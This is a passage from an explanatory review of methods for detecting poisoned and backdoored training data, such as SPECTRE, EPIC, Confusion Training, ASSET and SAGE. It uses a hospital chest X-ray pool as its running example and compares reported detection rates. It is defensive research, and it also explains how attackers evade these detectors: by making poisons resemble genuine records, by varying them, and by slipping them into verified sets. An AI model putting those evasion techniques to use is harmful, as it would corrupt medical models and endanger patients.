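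These conditions were favourable because poisons made up at least 10% of the class in the reported tests. On the road signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor at 10% or below. At much lower shares, k-means may fail to separate the poisons. It splits the class to minimise the spread within the two groups, and cutting a large class roughly in half along some natural difference may reduce that spread more than isolating 250 poisons would.

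Later work supports this concern. Qi and colleagues added 150 poisons to CIFAR-10, about 3% of the target class, and tried six existing attacks. Activation clustering found all the poisons in one attack, about a third in three others and none in the remaining two. Each figure is an average of three runs, so "about a third" could mean that the method worked in one run and failed in the other two. Spectral signatures found between 54% and 98% of the poisons. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) describes a later variant called SCAn, which replaces k-means with a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions. In Qi and colleagues' test, SCAn did better than k-means on four of the six attacks but missed every poison in another.

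### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness in the spectral method. The direction in which records vary most may be unrelated to the poison. In chest X-rays, for example, it might reflect the patient's build or the exposure of the film.

Suppose, for example, that the genuine X-rays in a class have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, which reflects exposure, and 1 along a second. Poisons make up 5% of the class and have the same spread, but their centre lies 6 units, or six standard deviations, from the genuine centre along the second direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 2.7, compared with 100 along the first. The spectral method therefore ranks the records by exposure and misses the poisons.

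Whitening fixes this by rescaling the data so that genuine records vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variance along the exposure direction falls to about 1, while the variance along the poisoned direction is 2.7. The rescaling has to use the covariance of the genuine records alone, because using the covariance of all the records would give every direction a variance of exactly 1, including the poisoned one.

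A developer who doesn't know which records are genuine cannot calculate their covariance directly. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, a statistical method designed to give nearly the right answer even when a small share of the data is corrupt. SPECTRE works in three steps.

1. Compress the representations to their k main directions. This is necessary because the CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 numbers each, and a class of 5,000 images is far too small to estimate a covariance of that size.
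2. Estimate the centre μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the genuine records robustly, and replace each compressed representation h with h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
3. Score every record and delete the highest scorers, again one and a half times the assumed number of poisons.

In the third step, SPECTRE scores each record by its squared distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions that still vary more after whitening. Weighting all directions equally would hide a signal confined to one of them, and using only the top direction would miss poisons that spread over several. A setting called α controls the weighting. Zero gives the plain squared distance, an infinite value gives the top direction alone, and Hayase and colleagues used 4 throughout.

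SPECTRE also tries different values of k and different classes, and chooses the combination with the highest average score. It therefore deletes records from only one class, whereas the original spectral method deletes some from every class. Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE identified the attacker's target class in every test where the undefended attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

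On CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE and the original method both removed the backdoor when there were 500 poisoned images. With 250, the attack success rate was still 88% after the original method but fell to 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125, the original method raised the attack success rate from 63% to 83% because it deleted genuine images and left the poisoned ones in place. A detector's mistakes can therefore strengthen a backdoor as well as waste data.

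The result for 250 poisons conflicts with Tran and colleagues' finding that the original method works well against that many. The two groups used different triggers and mostly different pairs of classes. Hayase and colleagues say that the poisoned direction often has low variance in real data, and that the original method failed against most of the attacks they tried. The method's success seems to depend heavily on the details of the attack.

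Robust estimation accounted for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In a harder version of the test, the attacker divided 125 poisons among three pixel triggers. The detector found none without whitening. It found 37 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance and 123 with whitening based on the robust covariance. SPECTRE also removed every poison in nine tests of a clean-label attack, with 62 to 250 poisons, while the original method did so in only two. The clean-label poisons were still separable from clean images because the attacker had distorted each poisoned image to make it hard to classify, so the network came to rely on the trigger.

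Qi and colleagues' independent comparison also favoured SPECTRE, which found at least 96% of the poisons in all six existing attacks.

Two of SPECTRE's requirements are awkward for a hospital. First, it needs an estimate of the poison rate, and it deletes its quota of records whether or not any are poisoned. In Qi and colleagues' test on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it deleted 1.5% of the images. Second, the guarantee for its robust estimator assumes bell-shaped data and requires a number of records that grows in proportion to k²/ε². With only ten directions (k = 10) and a poisoned share of 0.05% (ε = 0.0005), that is about 400 million records before multiplying by any constants. The estimator could still work on smaller datasets, as it did on CIFAR-10, but its guarantee does not cover 250 poisoned images among a million X-rays.

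### A test on chest X-rays

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Suresh Tamang, September 2026) tests the two older methods separately and combined. It uses CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of real chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia and reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, with 4,708 images in its training set.

Tamang added a white 3-by-3-pixel square near the bottom right corner of some images and changed their labels to a fixed target class, which was "normal" for the X-rays. The poison rates were 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%. For each combination of dataset and rate, Tamang trained a small network for ten passes over the data, using five different seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices), for 40 runs in all.

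The clustering version, which differed slightly from Chen and colleagues', compressed the activations with principal component analysis and flagged the smaller group only if it made up at most 35% of its class. The spectral version replaced each score with the record's rank within its class to make scores comparable across classes. The result given for this score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned record ranks above a randomly chosen genuine one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

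| Dataset | Poison rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success rate | Recall of clustering | AUROC of spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
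| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

(The last three columns are averages over five seeds.)

On the chest X-rays, clustering found an average of at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every poison rate. It flagged none of the 4,708 clean images in any of the five control runs. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate, clustering found no poisoned images and the spectral score was close to chance, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of the test images.

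Tamang also averaged the two outputs into a fused score. On the chest X-rays, this ranked poisons better than the spectral score did, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every rate. But when clustering flagged nothing on CIFAR-10, the fused ranking was identical to the spectral one and also failed. A stricter rule flagged an image only if clustering flagged it and its spectral score was in the top tenth of its class. In the one chest X-ray run reported in detail, clustering alone had found all 235 poisons with no false positives, so the stricter rule could not improve precision. It could flag only about 145 of the 1,449 images in the class, which lowered recall to 61.7%.

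### What the contamination formula explains

The failure on CIFAR-10 has a simple likely cause. Let p be the poison rate and q the target class's share of the dataset before the attack. Since the attacker moves images from other classes into the target class, that class grows to a share q + p, and the poisoned part of it is

p / (q + p).

Each CIFAR-10 class holds 10% of the images. At a poison rate of 10%, the poisoned images double the size of the target class and make up 50% of it (0.10/0.20). Normal X-rays make up 25.8% of the chest dataset, so at the same poison rate about 28% of that class is poisoned (0.10/0.358). The measured figure was 28.0%.

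The clustering detector ignores any group larger than 35% of its class. Even if k-means had separated the poisoned images correctly on CIFAR-10, they would have formed half the class and been ignored. The formula gives a limit of about a 5.4% poison rate for CIFAR-10, which explains why clustering still worked at 5%. For the chest X-rays, the limit would be about 13.9%, above the highest rate tested. The better result on the medical images may therefore be due more to the size of the target class than to anything specific to X-rays.

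Tamang confirmed that the detector flagged none of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in any of the five runs, but did not inspect the groups that k-means had formed, so whether they matched the poisoned images is still unknown. Even if they did, raising the limit would not fully solve the problem, because group size cannot distinguish poisoned images from clean ones when half the class is poisoned.

The 35% limit does not affect the spectral score, and Tamang does not explain why the score fails. Tran and colleagues' formulas suggest a reason. The average of a mixed class lies between the two centres, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the genuine centre and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. When ε is small, the genuine records are close to the average and the poisoned records are far from it. At 50%, the two groups are equally far from the average on opposite sides, and squaring the distance removes the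 difference in sign, so they receive similar scores. This is also why the method's guarantee requires ε to be below one half. The explanation fits the numbers, but confirming it would require inspecting the saved scores.

The gradual decline of the spectral score on the chest X-rays has a different cause. Images are ranked within each class, so some images rank high even in a class with no poisons. Even if the score placed every poison above every genuine image in the target class, the AUROC at a 10% poison rate could reach only about 0.90. The measured value was 0.894, so the spectral method evidently separated the poisons almost perfectly within their class, and much of the fused score's advantage comes from the way the test compared classes. On CIFAR-10 at the same rate, the ceiling would be about 0.78, so ranking within classes does not account for a drop to 0.545.

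In the control runs on clean CIFAR-10, clustering flagged nothing with three of the seeds, but with the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 genuine images, or 3.46% and 3.00% of the dataset. Tamang suggested that some networks may have picked up natural subgroups within a class, but did not establish the cause. The counts are consistent with that explanation. They equal 34.6% and 30.0% of a single class of 5,000 images, both below the 35% limit, as would happen if one clean class had split unevenly. Chen and colleagues had already seen clean classes split 70 to 30, and a 35% limit would flag the smaller part of those. In a hospital's dataset, the choice of seed could determine whether thousands of genuine records were flagged.

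The test has other limits. One author ran it on tiny images, with one fixed trigger and nobody trying to evade the detectors, and it did not include SPECTRE. In one of the five chest runs at the 10% rate, the classifier was right on only 46.8% of clean test images, which is worse than always answering "pneumonia", and the cause is unknown. The fixed trigger is a less serious limitation. Aseervatham and colleagues argue that fixed patterns remain the more realistic threat from an insider with access to training data, since triggers that vary from image to image often also require control over the training process.

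### When poisons resemble genuine records

A more capable attacker can try to prevent this separation. Qi and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that an attacker who controls only a small part of the training data can design poisons whose representations overlap with those of genuine images. SPECTRE, the strongest detector in their comparison, then found less than 7% of the poisons. Deleting the flagged images and retraining the model did not disable the backdoors. The overlap was incomplete, since Qi and colleagues could still see some difference between the two groups when they used the true labels, but a defender would not have those labels.

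The detectors still have some use, because many attackers will copy a published method without adapting it. But a clean result from one of them is weak evidence that a dataset is safe, because the attacker may have planned for that detector.

It is unclear whether poisons separate in full-size medical images. A normal chest X-ray has far more detail than one of 28 by 28 pixels, and a larger network has more ways to represent it, which could make a trigger easier or harder to isolate. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors in medical foundation models, large networks pretrained for use on many tasks, with chest X-rays and images of tissue. On one set of COVID X-rays, its defence reduced the attack's success to 5.1%, while none of four methods that alter the input image brought it below 52%. But the defence works on the prompt given to the model and does not identify poisoned training records,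 so its results do not show how spectral signatures or clustering would perform.

The low poison rates expected in practice, such as the 0.025% in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, are at least as serious a problem. In one version of that scenario, all 250 poisons come from one of 50 institutions, which also contributes about 20,000 genuine records. Abtahi and colleagues say statistical detection would miss such a small share, which may be true of the pooled data. But within that institution's records, the poison rate would be about 1.2%, close to the range in which clustering worked on the small X-rays. Running the detectors on each institution's records separately might help, but none of the experiments described here tried it.

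## Detectors that use training behaviour or verified examples

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all depend on poisoned and genuine records having different representations, but an attacker can make these overlap. Some later methods instead follow or disrupt the training process, since a poison has to affect training to do any harm. Others compare each record with its neighbours or with a verified set, a small set of examples that experts have checked and marked as genuine or poisoned. The experiments in this section used photographs, road signs, computer programs and network traffic, but no patient records.

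### EPIC

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. Each record contributes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error on that record. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents EPIC, a method that deletes records whose gradients are unlike any others in their class.

The idea comes from what a clean-label attack on a single scan has to achieve. The poisons must together push the network in the same direction as a copy of the target scan with the wrong label would. If x_t is the target, y_adv the wrong label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, then p poisons have to satisfy

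∇L(x_t, y_adv; θ) ≈ (1/p) Σ ∇L(x_i, y_i; θ)

throughout training. The attacker can alter each image only slightly, however, and for most images a slight change is not enough to bring the gradient close to the target's. Yang and colleagues took 500 poisons and searched for the smallest group that still made the attack work. When they trained the network from scratch, about 8% of the poisons (some 40 images) were enough. In transfer learning, where the developer takes an existing network and retrains only its last layer, the share was about 90%, because the attacker has far fewer numbers to match.

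Each of these effective poisons starts from a different photograph, and its gradient approaches the target's by a different route. Early in training, the poison becomes isolated, with a gradient unlike those of its own class or the other effective poisons. Koh and colleagues' poisons, by contrast, escaped the older filters by resembling one another. EPIC looks for the isolated poisons.

1. Train the network on all the records for 10 to 30 passes.
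2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are records whose gradients best represent those of the rest. Yang and colleagues used between 10% and 30% of the data as medoids.
3. Assign every record to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Delete any medoid that has attracted no other record.
5. Carry on training with what remains, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned by Geiping and colleagues' attack, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, compared with 10% for spectral signatures and 11% for activation clustering. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. With a milder setting, accuracy was 92.5% and 2.3% of attacks succeeded. EPIC also reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger from 79% to 12%. In transfer learning, it stopped nearly all attacks without reducing accuracy.

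EPIC needs neither a verified set nor an estimate of the poison rate. Yang and colleagues prove that deleting records has little effect on training if it changes the total gradient only a little. But patients with a rare disease contribute so little to that total that the condition could hold even if EPIC deleted all of them. An attacker might try to defeat EPIC with poisons whose gradients form a cluster. Yang and colleagues expect this to require a prohibitive amount of computation, but they did not build such an attack.

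### Confusion Training

EPIC monitors an ordinary training run. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders should instead interfere with training. After the attacker supplies the data, the defender controls everything that follows and can train a network solely to expose poisoned samples, even if it performs badly otherwise.

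Their method, Confusion Training, teaches a network the wrong answers for genuine data. It needs a verified set of genuine records.

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the usual way, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect dataset with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the verified set, with each label replaced by a random wrong one. Draw new wrong labels every time, so that the network cannot memorise them.
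3. Drop the records with the highest loss from the suspect batches and repeat, so that poisons make up a growing share of what the network sees.
4. Go back to the full dataset and flag the records whose labels the network still predicts.

The loss in step 2 is

[loss on the suspect batch + (λ − 1) × loss on the mislabelled batch] / λ,

with λ above 2, so that the mislabelled batch counts for more. In the chest X-rays, the network would keep seeing clear lungs labelled "pneumonia" and diseased lungs labelled "no finding", and would lose the ability to label genuine X-rays correctly. The mislabelled images do not contain the attacker's trigger, so the link between the trigger and its label survives. This reverses the logic of the loss filter, which flags the records a model fits badly. Here a good fit is the suspicious sign.

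Qi and colleagues tested Confusion Training against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 images in the verified set. It found at least 96% of the poisons each time and flagged no more than 3.5% of the genuine images. They also tested it on 600,000 programs in a malware dataset, where the task has only two labels, like that of the pneumonia classifier. It found more than 99% of the poisons but flagged 3% to 4% of the genuine programs.

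The group had designed two of the attacks in its other paper to make representations overlap. Confusion Training found at least 94% of those poisons on both CIFAR-10 and a collection of road signs. SPECTRE found 78% of one attack's poisons and 90% of the other's on CIFAR-10, but none on the road signs. In the other paper, SPECTRE had found less than 7% on CIFAR-10. The choice of network may explain the difference between the two papers' CIFAR-10 results, since Qi and colleagues show that the poisons from one of these attacks separate much more clearly in a large network than in a small one.

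The false-positive rate depends heavily on the size of the verified set. With 250 verified images instead of 2,000, Confusion Training flagged up to 21.4% of the genuine images, and it flagged 12.5% of a dataset that contained no poison. Qi and colleagues explain that a smaller set represents the genuine data less well, so the network can still fit many genuine records. A genuine X-ray that resembles nothing in the verified set would be at particular risk of being flagged, because the mislabelled batches would do little to disturb what the network had learned about it.

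Confusion Training did much better on a larger dataset. On 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, 1% of them poisoned, it found over 99% of the poisons and flagged only about 0.1% of the genuine images. Qi and colleagues suspect that genuine images are harder for a network to memorise when the dataset is large and the task is difficult. The test dataset is close in size to the pool of a million X-rays, but it contained about 13,000 poisons, while the pool contains 250.

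### ASSET

*ASSET* tackles the problem of very few poisons directly. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, also train a network against itself with the help of a verified set of genuine examples, but they do not need labels for it. A classifier produces one number for each possible label, and their basic loss is the variance of those k numbers:

L = (1/k) Σ (f_c − f̄)²,

where f_c is the number for label c and f̄ is the average. The loss is zero when the network shows no preference for any label. Training alternates between two steps.

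1. Take a batch from the verified set and adjust the network to make the loss smaller.
2. Take a batch from the suspect dataset and adjust the network to make the loss larger. (If the dataset has labels, ASSET uses the ordinary prediction error in this step.)

Genuine records in the suspect dataset resemble those in the verified set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned records end up with a high loss because nothing offsets the effect of the second step on them.

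When poisons are scarce, though, nearly every suspect batch consists of genuine records, and the second step outweighs the first. Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop, in which a small two-layer network selects the records in each suspect batch that are most likely to be poisons, using representations from an ordinary model trained on the poisoned data. The second step then uses only the selected records.

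ASSET sets its own cut-off by putting aside the half of the records with the highest loss and fitting a bell-shaped curve to the losses of the rest. It then flags any record whose loss would be extremely improbable under that curve. Unlike SPECTRE, it does not require a hospital to guess the poison rate, but fewer than half of the records must be poisoned.

With a verified set of 1,000 images, ASSET found 90.7% to 100% of the poisons across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged 0% to 8.09% of the genuine images. The most informative case is Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor whose faint trigger imitates the features of the target class. Pan and colleagues planted 25 Narcissus poisons among the 50,000 images (0.05%). Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of test images. ASSET found 92% of the poisons and flagged 0.34% of the genuine images, and retraining then reduced the attack's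 success rate to 9.7%. Confusion Training found none of the poisons and flagged 5.5% of the genuine images. The best of the other six detectors found 12% of the poisons.

That poison rate is only twice the 0.025% of the hypothetical X-ray case, so this result is some of the most relevant evidence available. ASSET deleted 23 poisons and about 170 genuine images.

ASSET also works with pretrained networks, which a hospital may adapt instead of training one from scratch. In four transfer-learning tests, it found 97% of the poisons on average, compared with 70% for SPECTRE and 47% for spectral signatures. Pan and colleagues attribute the other two methods' weaker results to the pretraining, which leaves poisoned and genuine images closer together in the network's representations.

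Pan and colleagues support their approach with Le Cam's bound, a classic result in statistics. According to this bound, the smallest error any detector can achieve in telling two distributions apart is ½(1 − d), where d is the total variation distance between them. If no poison could ever occur naturally, d is 1 and a perfect detector exists. That is a strong assumption, and it fails for the poison in the earlier blood-test example, whose values an ordinary patient might have. Even where a perfect detector exists, 1,000 verified examples may not be enough to find it. If a genuine X-ray shows a condition missing from the verified set, ASSET's first step does little to offset its second, and ASSET may treat the X-ray as a poison.

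### Whether people can recognise poisons

Researchers can take their clean examples from a benchmark's test set, as Pan and colleagues did. A hospital would have to produce its own, most obviously by asking experts to review some of the records. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can identify clean examples this way.

Forty-eight annotators from three data-labelling companies checked 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each set contained 100 poisoned images from a different attack. Three annotators checked each set, and nobody checked more than one. They saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

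The annotators missed 8% of the poisons when an attack changed only the labels, and 11% when it changed both the image and the label. When an attack altered the image but left the label correct, they missed more than 86%, compared with about 90% for random guessing. The 86% figure comes from 15 of the 48 annotators, because five of the 16 attacks left the label correct.

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. If that average applied to the clean-label sets, a typical annotator would have flagged about 82 clean images and 14 poisons, for a precision of 15%.

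A radiologist looking at a full-size X-ray has more knowledge and far more detail to work with than someone judging a picture 32 pixels wide. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that resolution and subject matter may affect the results. But attackers design clean-label changes to be too faint to notice, and expertise in lung disease may not help reveal them. False labels could also be harder to catch in X-ray datasets than they were in CIFAR-10, because they would be mixed in with accidental labelling errors.

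### What a few missed poisons do

A poisoned record that goes undetected can do more damage in a verified set than elsewhere, because the defence treats it as an example of normal data. Zeng and colleagues added poisoned examples to the clean sets that five defences rely on.

| Defence | Size of clean set | Poisons in it | Result with a pure set | Result with the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector (finds poisoned images) | 100 | 1 | Finds 99.95% of poisons | Finds 3% |
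| MNTD (recognises backdoored networks) | 1,000 | 10 | AUROC of 0.999 | AUROC of 0.628 |
| I-BAU (removes a backdoor from a trained network) | 1,000 | 8 | 13% of attacks succeed | 82% succeed |
| Neural Cleanse (also removes a backdoor) | 1,000 | 30 | 19% of attacks succeed | 63% succeed |
| MW-Net (trains despite false labels) | 100 | 20 | Accuracy of 91% | Accuracy of 82% |

According to the paper's summary, these defences become unreliable at less than 1% contamination, which slightly overstates the evidence. Only I-BAU was tested below 1%, at 0.8%. The Frequency Detector became useless when 1% of images were bad. MNTD also failed at 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy at 20%.

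Confusion Training and ASSET were not among the five, but the same weakness could affect them. If a poison entered the verified set for Confusion Training, the network would see the trigger with random wrong labels and might begin to ignore it. The network's predictions would then no longer match the other poisons' labels, and the method would miss them.

### Meta-Sift

Since people cannot reliably select clean examples, Zeng and colleagues propose a program, Meta-Sift, to select them. This is easier than detecting poisons, because Meta-Sift only needs to select a few hundred or thousand records that are all genuine, and can leave most of the poisoned records unidentified.

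A network trained only on genuine records should perform badly on poisoned ones, because its training data contained neither the trigger nor the false labels. Meta-Sift therefore searches for the split of the dataset that makes a network trained on one part perform worst on the other. Trying every split would take far too long, so the program gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually.

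1. Train a network briefly on all the records.
2. Use a second, very small network to turn each record's loss into a weight.
3. Update the main network on the weighted records, then adjust the small network so that low weights go to records the main network predicts badly.
4. Repeat the process with several pairs of networks, and have each pair score randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the records.
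5. Average the weights and select the highest-scoring records in each class.

In 12 attack settings on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. The five older scoring methods in the comparison rarely managed this and were sometimes worse than picking images at random. Under clean-label attacks on a dataset of 39,209 road-sign images, Meta-Sift's selection stayed nearly free of poisoned images only up to about 2,000 images.

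Meta-Sift may select too narrow a range of genuine records for a hospital. It tends to select records that a network can easily predict from the others, even after cropping and blurring, and these are probably textbook cases. A verified set of textbook cases could contain no poisoned records and still leave out the unusual patients whom Confusion Training and ASSET are most likely to flag. Zeng and colleagues balanced the selection by class but did not examine how varied it was within each class.

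### Deep k-NN and SAGE

Deep k-NN needs no verified set. It finds the k records whose representations are closest to a given record's and flags the record if its label differs from the most common label among them. This suits clean-label attacks on a single target. A poisoned X-ray correctly labelled "no finding" may have a representation close to that of a scan that shows pneumonia, so most of its neighbours will be labelled "pneumonia". The method relies on correct neighbour labels, so it is weaker against attacks that change labels. With k set to the number of records in a typical class, a record with a correct but uncommon diagnosis can also be flagged because too few other patients have it.

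Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a verified set that contains both confirmed poisons and genuine examples. They point out that careful inspection may find both, and that the poisons are more informative. A defender who has a few poisons can look for records that resemble them, instead of having to suspect every record that differs from the genuine examples.

Their standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has just 22 images, two genuine ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A classifier trained on so few would overfit, meaning that it would memorise them without learning anything general, so SAGE does not train on them at all. It uses a network that has already learned, from a separate collection of photographs called CIFAR-100, to place images with the same label close together. For each record i in the suspect dataset, SAGE calculates the score

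ĝ_i = Σ exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j)) g_j / Σ exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j)).

Both sums run over the verified examples j. z is an image's representation, sim is the cosine similarity between two representations (1 if they point in the same direction), and g_j is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified genuine image. τ controls how much more weight the closest examples get. The score is the weighted share of poisons among the verified examples, and SAGE deletes the record if the score is 0.5 or more.

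Suppose τ is 13 and a record has a similarity of 0.5 to all 20 genuine examples. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.8, the score is 0.83 and SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.6, the score is 0.27 and SAGE keeps it. A record that is equally dissimilar to every example in the verified set scores 2/22, or 0.09. Unlike the outlier filters, SAGE therefore keeps an unusual record unless it is unusual in the same way as the poisons.

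### What each method removed

Han and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons among the 50,000 images. They used three clean-label attacks that each target a single image, at three limits on how far the attacker could alter each pixel, and ran every combination 20 times. Two attacks (feature collision and bullseye polytope) involved transfer learning, and the third (gradient matching) training from scratch. The ranges below run from the lowest average to the highest.

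| Method | Images removed | Poisons among them | Genuine images among them | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 769–995 | 480–500 | 272–506 | 0–5% |
| Deep k-NN | 205–406 | 19–219 | 186–188 | 0–20% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 24–105 | 895–976 | 15–60% |
| EPIC, transfer learning | 9,190–9,290 | 374–481 | 8,736–8,863 | 0–15% |
| EPIC, from scratch | 19,405–20,174 | 57–60 | 19,347–20,115 | 5–10% |

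SAGE caught at least 96% of the poisons. Between 35% and 51% of the images it deleted were genuine, which amounted to about 0.5% to 1% of all the genuine images. Deep k-NN deleted fewer genuine images than any other method, about 187 each time, but it missed most of the poisons, so genuine images made up 46% to 91% of its deletions. The Meta-Sift figures are not a fair test of that method, because Han and colleagues deleted the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, while its purpose is to identify the cleanest images at the top of the ranking.

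When models were trained from scratch, EPIC deleted about 40% of the dataset but caught fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons on average. Deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 200. Yet no more than 10% of the attacks succeeded, compared with at least 75% without a defence. Yang and colleagues' account of effective poisons offers an explanation. Only about 40 of the poisons may have mattered, and those are the isolated ones that EPIC deletes, while the ineffective ones form large clusters, which it keeps. Recall can therefore be a poor guide to whether a defence has stopped an attack. But EPIC also deleted nearly 20,000 genuine images, and a loss on that scale would be hard to justify with patient records.

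SAGE reduced accuracy more in training from scratch than in transfer learning. In transfer learning, accuracy fell from about 94.6% to between 92.6% and 94.3%, while EPIC lost almost nothing. In training from scratch, it fell from about 94.9% to around 90%, a loss of up to 5.1 percentage points. EPIC did worse there, at about 88%, and Confusion Training slightly better, at 90% to 91%. The deletions alone may not explain the loss, because Deep k-NN's accuracy also fell by about five points in the same tests, although it deleted fewer than 250 images (under 0.5% of the dataset). The cause remains unclear without a comparison that deletes the same number of images at random.

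Han and colleagues planted 250 poisons in Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. SAGE deleted 187 images, of which 126 were poisons. The attack's success rate fell from 30% (six of 20 runs) to 10% (two of 20), and accuracy did not fall. EPIC deleted about 40,000 images, and the attack's success rate stayed at 30%.

SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Han and colleagues tried four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the images each time.

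| Attack | Success without a defence | Success after SAGE | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | −2.4 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | +0.3 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | −0.5 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 0.0 |

A backdoor that works 46% of the time is still useful to an attacker. Activation clustering, SPECTRE and Confusion Training all did better than SAGE against Narcissus but worse against the three "Wicked" attacks, in which the attacker chooses the images to poison more carefully. FLARE, a detector that uses activations from every layer of a network, cut the success rate of all four attacks to about 10% or less, but model accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. The paper gives no removal counts for the backdoor tests, so it is unknown how many genuine images SAGE deleted.

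Confusion Training reduced Narcissus to 9.9% in this test but failed completely in Pan and colleagues' test. This test used 500 Narcissus poisons (a poison rate of 1%), while theirs used only 25 (0.05%). Differences in the set-up may also have contributed, but a method that works at the higher rate may not work at the lower one.

### Verified sets of patient records

The make-up of SAGE's verified set mattered more than its size. When the genuine examples were spread evenly over the ten classes, SAGE needed only two verified poisons to find most of the rest, and it deleted about 180 to 220 genuine images. When Han and colleagues picked the genuine examples at random, regardless of class, SAGE needed about five verified poisons and deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 genuine images. The paper's main removal counts imply somewhat higher losses for an even set, about 350 to 500 genuine images against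 the same attacks, and Han and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. On either figure, SAGE deleted several times more genuine images when coverage was uneven. If a class has no genuine example in the verified set, its images have no suitable example to match, and the poisons carry more weight in the score.

A verified set of X-rays would need variety within each label as well as balance between labels. "No finding" covers children and the elderly, people with pacemakers or old surgery, and films from many different machines. Han and colleagues tested only balance between labels, but the same reasoning applies within a label, since a detector can match a genuine X-ray only if the verified set contains a similar one. Two examples for every combination of two labels, four age bands and 50 hospitals would come to 800 records. Random sampling would still not cover rare diseases. If one patient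 in 10,000 has a condition, a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 10% chance of including at least one such patient, so the developers would have to search for them deliberately.

Finding poisons to include would be harder still. At a poison rate of 0.025%, a perfect inspector would have to check about 8,000 randomly chosen X-rays to find two. An inspector who missed 86% of poisons, as the annotators did, would need to check about 57,000. A hospital would probably obtain confirmed poisons only by investigating an incident, such as a compromised account. Those poisons would come from one attack, and SAGE assumes that the remaining poisons resemble them. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective. Han and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

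The verified set is easier to keep clean when poisoned records are rare. If 0.025% of records are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 2% chance of containing one before anybody checks it, and a sample of 1,000 about a 22% chance. If 1% are poisoned, the chance for a sample of 100 is 63%. But sampling small groups more heavily, as good coverage requires, increases the risk if the attacker has targeted one of them, as Kulkarni and colleagues did when they flipped labels by age and sex.

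The annotators' results suggest that a hospital should check where a record came from rather than rely on how it looks. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders create their own clean examples, for instance by taking and labelling new photographs. A hospital could take new X-rays directly from its scanners and have two radiologists label them independently. For older records, it could compare the training copy with the original file, which would reveal changes too faint for anyone to see. The comparison would fail if an insider had altered the archive itself, and collecting new X-rays that cover the rarer diseases would take a long time.

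In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) note that expert checking is also expensive for network traffic and malware, where only specialists can tell whether somebody has tampered with the data. They tested a defence called Selective Amnesia, which makes a trained network forget everything and then retrains it on clean examples. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not stop it completely. In a pool of a million X-rays, 5% would mean 50,000 verified records. SAGE needs far fewer, but Han and colleagues warn that its performance may decline on medical images, and they did not measure the effect of wrongly marking a poisoned record as genuine. In a verified set with only two examples per class, one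 such mistake would corrupt half of the examples for that class.

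## Running detectors over millions of records and documents

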